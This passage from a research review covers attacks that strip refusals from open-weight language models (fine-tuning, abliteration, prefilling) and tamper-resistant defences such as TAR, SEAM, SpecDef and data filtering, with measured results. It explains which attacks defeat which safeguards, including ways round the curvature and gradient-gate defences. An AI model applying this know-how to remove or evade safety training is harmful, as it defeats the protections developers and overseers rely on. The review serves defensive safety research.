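Other large providers still offer fine-tuning. In June 2026, Google's customers could tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and some Gemini 2.5 models, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). Google Cloud advises customers to switch off a tuned model's thinking or set it to the minimum, because the training data contain no reasoning. This may weaken the model's refusals if Gemini, like gpt-oss, does part of its refusing while it reasons. Amazon offers managed fine-tuning of Claude on its Bedrock service, according to the software company Tessl.

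According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, fine-tuning interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. A gap remains because a provider can withdraw a tuned model or end its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing.

### Fine-tuning compared with abliteration

For someone with the weights, the two attacks differ little in cost. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of abliterating a 70B model at under $5, and *Badllama 3* puts fine-tuning one at under $2.50. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, calls fine-tuning the cheapest route and says abliteration becomes harder as models get larger.

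Fine-tuning and abliteration differ more in what the attacker must supply. Fine-tuning needs gradients and, usually, example answers, while the simplest kind of abliteration needs neither. Some fine-tuning attacks don't need example answers either. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes one called GRP-Obliteration, which uses reinforcement learning and starts from a single prompt.

Fine-tuning can change more than a directional edit, which removes one signal without training the model to give a useful answer. In Young's study, 16.8% of the edited models' responses were neither refusals nor, according to a classifier, harmful. Some of these were probably vague or evasive. Training on complete answers ought to reduce such responses by teaching the model what to write instead, though Young did not test that.

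Fine-tuning may also work where edits fail. One of Hossain and colleagues' hardened models was a Llama 3 8B trained with ReFAT, a defence that teaches a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed, and it was among the 21 that all scored above 0.74 under some attack. But their models are older than the newest in Young's comparison, so it remains untested whether a cheap fine-tune would remove the refusals that Young's edits left in Qwen3.8 27B. Edits can also work on models hardened against fine-tuning. When Kuo and colleagues abliterated a Llama 3.1 8B hardened with one such method, SEAM, the attack success rate rose above 70% on all three of their benchmarks.

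An attacker can combine abliteration with fine-tuning, which can make the model more capable as well as more willing to comply. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) scored answers from three versions of Llama 3.3 70B on the same tasks, with higher scores for better answers. An abliterated version scored slightly lower than the original, 0.81 compared with 0.87, but an abliterated version that was then fine-tuned scored 1.41.

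## Training meant to survive tampering

Ordinary refusal training does nothing to stop later training from undoing it. Several research groups have therefore added a training stage before release to try to keep a model refusing even after someone changes its weights. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives such changes. It has to withstand attackers who can read the published method and choose their data, settings and type of attack.

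### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed tampering attack resistance (TAR), which rehearses the attack during training. The method starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training, and repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
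2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Change the original weights so that the same attack would produce a safer copy.

The training minimises:

loss = λ₁ × average unsafety of the model after each simulated attack + λ₂ × damage to the model before any attack

To make refusals last, Tamirisa and colleagues measure unsafety with a preference loss, which is low when the attacked copy still favours a refusal over a harmful answer. They measure damage as the model's error in predicting ordinary text, plus the squared distance between its activations on that text and the starting model's. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between unsafety and damage.

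Step 3 would be very expensive to calculate exactly, because each original weight affects all 64 steps of the simulated attack. As a shortcut, they treat the attack as a fixed shift s in the weights θ. They compute the gradient at the shifted weights and apply it to the original ones:

new θ = θ − step size × gradient of unsafety at (θ + s)

How training measures unsafety matters a great deal. For a version meant to withhold hazardous knowledge, the researchers first tried to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible. The model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, but it then fell quickly and the attack succeeded. Training the attacked copy to spread its probabilities evenly over the possible next tokens worked better, blocking the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

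This version did well in their tests on Llama 3 8B. Averaged across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, it answered 35.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. The protection lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points across the versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

TAR protected refusals less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% for TAR (the paper's text gives 61.7%) and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates (the size of each training step) not used in the simulated attacks.

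### Making harmful training destructive

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach, called SEAM. They accept that an attacker can train the model on harmful data, and try to make that training ruin it. To do this, they compare two gradients: g_harm, computed on harmful answers, and g_use, computed on ordinary ones. SEAM minimises:

loss = −log( error on harmful answers ) + α × error on refusals + β × cosine similarity( g_harm, g_use )

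The last term is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. The first term pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The middle term teaches the model to refuse and keeps it usable. Without it, Wang and colleagues' model did little better than guessing on general tests.

A made-up model with two weights shows how the trap works. Suppose that g_harm is (3, 4) and g_use is (−4, −3), which gives a cosine similarity of −0.96. An attacker takes a step of size 0.01 against g_harm, which changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). The two errors then change by roughly:

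harmful answers: 3 × (−0.03) + 4 × (−0.04) = −0.25

ordinary answers: (−4) × (−0.03) + (−3) × (−0.04) = +0.24

The model gets better at harmful answers and worse at everything else by almost as much. But an attacker can train on harmful and ordinary data together. The sum of the gradients is (−1, 1), so the same step size changes the weights by (0.01, −0.01), and both errors fall by 0.01. The attack no longer damages the model's other abilities, but it progresses at one twenty-fifth of the speed.

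Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of this kind and report that SEAM withstood them. When harmful examples made up 20% of the training data, the harmfulness score, an average rating by a classifier, was 9.5% for a SEAM version of Llama 2 7B and 76.6% for the undefended model. They leave to future work attacks designed to gain harmful ability while preserving the model's other abilities.

In another test, they built the trap from seven categories of harmful content and attacked with seven others. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score was 0%, compared with 77.5% without the defence, and the model's average on four general tests fell from 50.9% to 26.6%. At the lowest learning rate, the harmfulness score was 11.7%, compared with 27.1% without the defence, and the general average was still 49.7%. Elsewhere in the paper, they count a model as compromised if it scores above 10% for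 harmfulness and above 30% on the general tests. By that rule, the attack at the lowest learning rate narrowly succeeded.

### Scrambling harmful representations

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, train a model until the activations it produces while processing harmful text are at right angles to those of the original model. For example, if the original activation were (3, 4), the new one might be (4, −3), since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The later layers then lack the signal needed to continue a harmful answer.

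Developers designed this method mainly to resist jailbreak prompts, and it barely affects ordinary conversation. Llama 3 8B scored 8.0 with it and 8.1 without it. But Tamirisa and colleagues found that it gave no protection against fine-tuning. After their five attacks, the average success rate was 84.8%, higher than for the ordinary model.

### Changing the attack slightly

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published in December 2024 by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others, re-examined claims of tamper resistance. According to summaries in later papers, small changes to the fine-tuning procedure broke defences that had withstood their developers' own tests.

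Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show how much the learning rate can matter. They counted the training steps needed to bring accuracy on WMDP's biology questions above 60% in versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers had suppressed hazardous biology knowledge. The table gives averages over three runs, with learning rates as multiples of the lowest one tested.

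| Defence | Lowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 300, but not in every run | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise (turns harmful activations into noise) | not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

A test at only the lowest rate would have shown TAR resisting the attack, with accuracy still at 31% after 510 steps. At the higher rates, TAR made the attack take about three to seven times longer, but 66 steps is still a very short training run.

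Hossain and colleagues also used their *TAMPERBENCH* attacks to compare defences. They first tested five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had published. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score, from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. This loss of ability affects everyone who downloads the model, not just attackers.

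They then applied seven defences themselves to three models of 8 billion parameters, using the settings from the original papers. Four of the defences left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing would give, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

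Many of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data were harmful. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack lowered the attacked Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuning hardly helped against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, where every version of the two defences they tuned still scored at least 0.82.

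Tamper-resistant training has generally held up less well in independent tests than in its developers' own. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to, because the model already has much of the harmful knowledge from pretraining. They trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with both defences, then tried abliteration and prefilling with one fixed, generic opening. They shortened TAR's simulated attacks from 64 steps to between 4 and 16 to limit refusals of harmless requests, so their TAR models may be weaker than the original. The table gives attack success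 rates in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, according to HarmBench's classifier.

| Benchmark | Defence | No attack | Fixed opening | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
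| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. TAR appears to have resisted it much better, especially on BeaverTails and HarmBench. However, TAR's HarmBench rate was already 29% without any attack, four times that of the undefended model.

The abliteration figures count a request as answered if any of 96 edited copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered it. To make each copy, Kuo and colleagues computed a refusal direction at one of the model's 32 layers and removed it from that layer's weights at one of three strengths. The best-of-96 measure is a poor guide to how well any single copy works, so they also tested smaller sets of copies, chosen either at random or by their success on a separate set of requests.

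| Benchmark | Defence | 1 random | 20 random | 1 selected | 10 selected | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4 | 39 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 19 | 6 | 15 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4 | 49 | 84 | 96 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 13 | 52 | 30 | 52 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5 | 56 | 8 | 93 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 30 | 66 | 40 | 61 | 77 |

Twenty random copies recovered about 60% of the full success rate on average, and ten selected copies recovered about 85%. Against SEAM, an attacker who tests the copies first needs very few of them. Against TAR on BeaverTails, the best single copy reached 6%, about the same as no attack.

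The two tables give different results for TAR. With all 96 copies, the first gives 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while the second gives 68% and 77%. The higher HarmBench figure is more plausible, since five random copies alone reached 52%. TAR therefore has a clear advantage only on BeaverTails, and even there the advantage depends on the test. In a separate experiment with another judge and held-out BeaverTails requests, abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests to a TAR model, compared with 98% for SEAM and 99% for a model with no defence.

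Smaller Llama models showed a similar gap. With TAR, abliteration succeeded on 16% of BeaverTails requests to the 1B model and 22% to the 3B model, compared with 38% and 41% with SEAM. Adding the fixed opening raised SEAM's figures to 61% and 80% but lowered TAR's. But on Gemma 3 1B, abliteration succeeded on 76% of requests even with TAR, so the protection does not carry over reliably to other model families.

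TAR also lowered the 8B model's MMLU score to 47.4%, compared with 68.0% without a defence and 63.0% with SEAM. Some of TAR's resistance may come from this lost ability, since a weaker model writes weaker harmful answers, which a judge is more likely to mark as failures. Kuo and colleagues suggest instead that TAR separates harmful from harmless requests more clearly in the activations.

They then tried to close the gap with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to a different attack. During training, it removes a refusal direction from each layer in turn and keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then minimises:

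loss = −log( error on harmful answers after the edit ) + 2 × error on refusals before the edit

As in TAR, training computes the first term's gradient at the altered weights and applies it to the original ones. On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

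On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 77% of requests, the same rate as without ART. Combining TAR and ART gave the best overall result, lowering the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration. The fine-tuning attack was fairly mild, since only 100 of its 1,000 training examples were harmful. Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection would require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

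### How far slower training can protect a model

Many tamper-resistance methods in effect make harmful training take longer. Rosati and colleagues asked how much protection this could give, and considered three ways to slow training down. A developer could place the model's weights at a point that training can't escape, but such points are rare, hard to find and easy to leave if the attacker adds noise. The developer could also move the weights further from the attacker's goal, but this doesn't help much because a pretrained model is already close to being good at most tasks. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. High curvature forces an attacker to take small steps, since large ones overshoot.

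A developer can raise the curvature without changing a single answer. Suppose that a model computes y = w × x with w = 2, the input x is 1, and an attacker wants y to be 3. With the loss ½(y − 3)², the gradient for w is −1, and a step of size 0.1 moves w to 2.1, a little closer to the goal. Now the developer replaces w with two weights, a = 0.001 and b = 2,000, whose product is still 2. The gradient for a is:

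(2 − 3) × 2,000 = −2,000

The same step size moves a from 0.001 to about 200, and the output jumps to about 400,000. A step size small enough for a would be well under a millionth, which would barely change the ordinary weights elsewhere in the model.

Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It stretches the largest components of a few weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds, and the model's scores on general tests hardly change. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a stretch factor of 10,000, attempts to relearn hazardous biology wrecked the model within about ten steps at every learning rate tested. Small factors can instead speed up training.

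But the developer's trick also works in reverse. In the toy model, the attacker can multiply a by b and get w back. Rosati and colleagues prove that hiding the extra layers better would not save the defence. If M is the largest stretch factor in any layer, an attacker can split each layer into k layers and share the stretching among them:

stretch per layer = M^(1/k)

With M at one million and k at 3, each layer is stretched by a factor of only 100. The attacker needs to add at most (k − 1) × n layers to a model with n layers. Under standard assumptions about the network, the proof covers any defense that works by raising curvature. SEAM's trap also depends on the direction of harmful training, so it is less clear that the proof applies to it.

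The protection grows much more slowly than the stretch factor. On SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, Rosati and colleagues stretched every layer and then undid the stretching. A factor of 100,000 forced the attacker to make the model about four times larger. A factor of 10 million raised this only to about ten times, with memory use going from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and each step taking 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They conclude that such methods can slow down attackers with little computing power or skill, but not well-funded ones.

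They also think slowing fine-tuning could be useful where there is no attacker, since harmless fine-tuning can accidentally erode refusals. SpecDef is a crude way to do this, because it also blocks useful fine-tuning. It should do nothing against prefilling, since it leaves the model's answers unchanged.

### Keeping back part of the model

Another approach is to publish most of the weights and protect the rest. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, call this a partially protected open-weight release. They insert a gate after the model's last layer that barely changes the forward calculation but blocks gradients from harmful examples, so training on those examples can't change the earlier layers.

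The gate recognises harmful examples by their activations. From a collection of harmful examples, the developer finds the directions in which their activations have almost no component, and builds a matrix W that keeps only those directions. For a new activation h, the gate computes:

r = length of hW ÷ length of h

If r is at or below a fixed threshold, the gate closes and no gradient passes. For example, if activations have three numbers and the third is zero in all the developer's harmful examples, W keeps only the third number. The harmful activation (3, 4, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), so r is 0 and the gate closes. The harmless activation (3, 0, 4) becomes (0, 0, 4), so r is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and the gate stays open.

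Without the gate, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench from 1% to 74%. With the gate, the rate stayed at 1%, and it was also unchanged in the other five combinations of model and dataset. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because Huang and colleagues set the threshold to block every harmful example in the developer's collection, and the attacker's training data came from the same collection. The gate blocked the gradients from that data, so the training changed nothing. On BeaverTails, the gate also blocked 31% of harmless examples for Llama and 21% for Qwen3 14B, which would hinder ordinary customers. When harmful examples unlike the developer's got through, large enough updates could break the gate.

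The scheme also depends on the attacker leaving the gate in place. The gate doesn't affect the model's answers, so anyone who can delete it gets back the original, unprotected model. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks by assuming that the developer encrypts the gate or merges it with neighbouring calculations, so that removing it takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They do not claim to have built a finished version. Rosati and colleagues likewise point to methods from computer security, such as hardware attestation, in which a chip proves that it is running approved software.

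A model released this way is not fully open, because users can't inspect or change the protected part. Depending on the method, they may also need the developer's key or approved hardware to run the model. Their access falls between a fine-tuning interface and a full set of weights. It is still enough for other attacks, because neither prefilling nor removing a refusal direction from the open layers involves gradients. To stop those attacks, the developer would have to control the template and hide the activations, which would make the release much like a hosted service.

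## What a model can still do once its refusals are gone

Removing refusals makes a model willing to answer, but it teaches the model nothing. The attacker gets what the model learned in training, less whatever the removal damaged. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, keep the two apart by scoring each response as a product:

usefulness = usable answer (1 or 0) × quality of the answer

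Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 5% of harmful requests, with an average answer quality of 0.8. Its average usefulness to an attacker is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. An edit that makes it answer 90% of requests but lowers the quality to 0.6 raises the average usefulness to 0.54. The attacker would accept the lower quality unless another model gives better answers without editing.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss of quality alone. The method is to make a model refuse questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics problems, then jailbreak it and check the answers. Only responses that got past the refusal count:

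jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

In the invented example, the tax is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 25%.

### What abliteration does to ability

Arditi and colleagues found that abliteration changed most benchmark scores by less than a point, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found much larger losses in reasoning models. The effect also depends on the tool. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, ran four public abliteration tools at their default settings on 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Many combinations failed or went untested, and only three models had scores for the original and for more than one tool. The table gives those models' accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Of the tools in the table, one searches through 50 variants of the edit and the other two make a single pass.

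| Model | Original | Search tool | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the single-pass results look no different from the originals. But the search tool's edit of Yi lowered its mathematics score by 18.8 points, a jailbreak tax of 27%, while lowering its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by only 1.6 points. Mathematics may suffer more because each problem takes several steps, and an error in one step carries into the rest.

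Removing Yi's refusals may not have to damage its mathematical ability, since another tool edited the model without any loss. But Young reports refusal rates only for the search tool, so the single-pass tools may have preserved more ability because they removed fewer refusals. Young acknowledges that a fair comparison would match the tools on how many refusals they remove.

Among the eight models with reported refusal rates, however, the edits that most disturbed answers to harmless prompts also left the most refusals. StableLM 2 12B still refused 54 of 100 harmful prompts after an edit that shifted its first-word predictions by a KL divergence of 1.6, while Zephyr 7B refused 2 after a shift of 0.08. Five of the eight edits, including the one that ruined Yi's arithmetic, exceeded the limit of 0.1 that Young set in the 2026 comparison.

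Even that limit is a weak check on lost ability. DeepSeek had the smallest shift, 0.04, but lost 4.5 points on GSM8K, while Mistral had a shift of 0.32 and lost almost nothing. An attacker who needs the model to calculate well has to test that directly, and can discard a bad edit and make another within the hour. Losses as large as Yi's therefore look like the result of accepting a tool's first output. The losses in reasoning models are harder to explain that way, because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their edits partly for coherent answers and the models still lost ability.

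People who can only send prompts lose some of the model's capability for a different reason. Many of their jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher or a role-play, so the model has to work through the disguise as well as the question. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on Anthropic's Claude models, using science questions with known answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% when thinking at maximum effort, partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss in their safety arguments. Someone with the weights needs no disguise and so avoids it.

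### Side effects on tasks with nothing to refuse

Tests of knowledge and arithmetic could miss a change in how a model weighs evidence. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such a change by having Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each play the research director of an investment fund. The models read the same briefings on companies listed in Warsaw and bet on whether each share price would go up or down. Each model made 5,400 decisions, answering five times for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks. The original models never refused, so any difference between a model and its abliterated version is a side effect of the edit.

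The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. When the models had to say what might be wrong with their own bet, the edited versions used fewer words for doubt and risk, falling from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Fafuła treats the opposite signs as the most surprising result, but Gemma's average change was tiny, although its share of bets with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. The edited models followed the required format about as well as the originals, and no model did better than holding the shares.

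Some apparent side effects of abliteration came from careless handling of the models. A pilot suggested that abliteration removes a model's doubts, but it compared two models whose weights had been compressed to about four bits each by different programs. In 45% of its cases, five answers to the same question did not all agree. With the weights as published, that figure was 5% to 9%, and the finding about doubt mostly disappeared. The edited Gemma also came with an outdated chat template that garbled its system prompt, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template.

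The optimism remained after both corrections, so it probably comes from the edit. It is less clear whether every abliteration would cause it, because one publisher made both edited models by a procedure that is not fully public, and the test covered a single task, in Polish, over 18 weeks in which the market mostly rose. A shift like this would matter little to someone who wants instructions, but more to a business that runs an "uncensored" model as an agent and assumes that only the refusals are gone.

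Software security shows both the gain and the side effects of removing refusals, because defenders use much the same vocabulary as attackers. Li and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B and an abliterated version to repair 59 known flaws in Java programs. They worded each request in three ways: as ordinary code review, as an authorised security audit, and with security jargon. The table counts the patches that reached each stage, with the two security wordings combined.

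| Stage reached | Ordinary wording, original (of 59) | Ordinary wording, edited (of 59) | Security wording, original (of 118) | Security wording, edited (of 118) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 32 | 40 | 21 | 80 |
| Program compiles | 11 | 19 | 5 | 39 |
| Passes all tests | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The edited model gave a usable patch about two thirds of the time however the request was worded, while the original's rate fell from 54% to 18% once the request mentioned security. The edited model's advantage therefore comes mostly from refusing less often. With ordinary wording, the original completely repaired slightly more flaws in all three programming languages tested. It repaired 7 of 65 in C and C++, compared with 4 for the edited model, and 6 of 71 in Python, compared with 5. These counts are too small to prove that the edit made the model worse at repairs.

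One result fits this account less well. Even with ordinary wording, an abliterated Qwen3.6 27B identified the faulty line on its first guess 10.0% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original. Both rates are low, and the study does not explain the gap.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An attacker with money can also make the model more capable by training it further. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of gpt-oss-120b, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The UK AI Security Institute considers such audits, done with full access to the model, one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models.

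For biology, they gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats. These included answering questions from public and internal sets, and finding errors that o3, a stronger OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they gave it a terminal and 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

OpenAI's threshold for concern in biology, which it calls High, is giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it. The tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. Most of the improvement came from losing its refusals and having a browser. It still fell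 well short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

Training for hacking achieved very little. The model had never refused those tasks, so refusals had not been hiding any ability. It mostly failed because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts at each.

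According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field even after this training. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests some other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Both findings supported OpenAI's decision to release it.

OpenAI did not give the other open models the same training, so those models could probably do more in the worst case than their scores showed, and gpt-oss probably added less new capability than the comparison suggested. But the training sets were small and the tools simple, and Wallace and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker might get further. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach the High capability threshold.

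The reassurance also goes out of date quickly, because it concerned one model's ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to CTC Sentinel, British and American government testers found that the hosted version completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the same month that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI could release gpt-oss without depending on its refusals because the model was not dangerous enough for them to matter much, but the developer of a stronger model cannot make that argument.

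### Requests from would-be terrorists

The gpt-oss study measured what a model could do with its refusals removed, while a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism looked mainly at whether models would comply. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, described the results in CTC Sentinel in July 2026. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt was a single text request for help with terrorism, with no jailbreak or retry. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some gave research as the reason, and some gave no reason.

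About a third of the responses gave help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The team judged this by having software run equivalent searches and comparing the results with the model's answers. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. In 15% of cases, the model warned about the request but still supplied the content.

Two of the 27 models were open-weight models whose safety training other people had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, far above the average, though these rates are rough because each model gave about 90 responses. The rates don't measure how good the answers were, and Hadley does not report answer quality separately for these two models.

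Hadley calls every figure in the pilot a lower bound, because real users ask follow-up questions and try again. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the team's list. Results from the two edited models don't show what would happen at the largest scale, where Hadley describes abliteration as uncertain and often damaging. He urges developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and to publish the results, and says he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has done so. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss comes close, although it used reinforcement learning instead of abliteration.

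### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text limits what a model can do, whether or not it refuses. Bypassing its refusals by abliteration or prefilling then gains an attacker little, because the model has little dangerous capability to unlock. The UK AI Security Institute ranks filtering and full-access audits as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering, but the institute noted in 2025 that none had published how their filters work or how well they perform.

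Partial filtering of training data may do very little. OpenAI halved the biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. When Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, apparently because a model can learn most of the same material from half of a large collection.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered far more strictly and trained models from scratch to measure the effect. Their filter has two stages:

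1. A program looks in each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in, which is about 92% of them.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as relevant to biological threats.

The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags, which is 8.4% of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The models differed only in their data, and each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

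O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A model can score 46% on it without knowing any biology by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second version in which the model never sees the options together. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests were not clearly lower.

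The models were also much harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text filtered out of their pretraining data, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

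The resistance looks less impressive when measured in money. The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single run costs about $50 and assume 10,000 steps are enough to restore what filtering removed. Training costs rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the same run on a 70B model might cost about $500. That is around a hundred times what Arditi and colleagues estimate for abliterating such a model, but still a small sum for the attacker with millions of dollars that OpenAI considered. The estimate leaves out the work of collecting suitable text, which may be the harder part for some subjects.

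### When the attacker supplies what is missing

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Circuit breakers stopped models from using the abstract but gave way to fine-tuning, which filtering resisted better. Combining the two helped against several attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

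O'Brien and colleagues say that a model adds little when it draws on a document, because anyone who can find the document can read it. Hadley disagrees, arguing that a model can combine sources, correct misunderstandings and coach someone over a long exchange. Much of the tuned gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from its browser, which suggests that access to documents can help a capable model considerably. The provider of a hosted model could make use of this by keeping sensitive material in a separate library and letting the model draw on it only for trusted users.

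O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping this would block later learning. This made the models slightly slower to relearn, but often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

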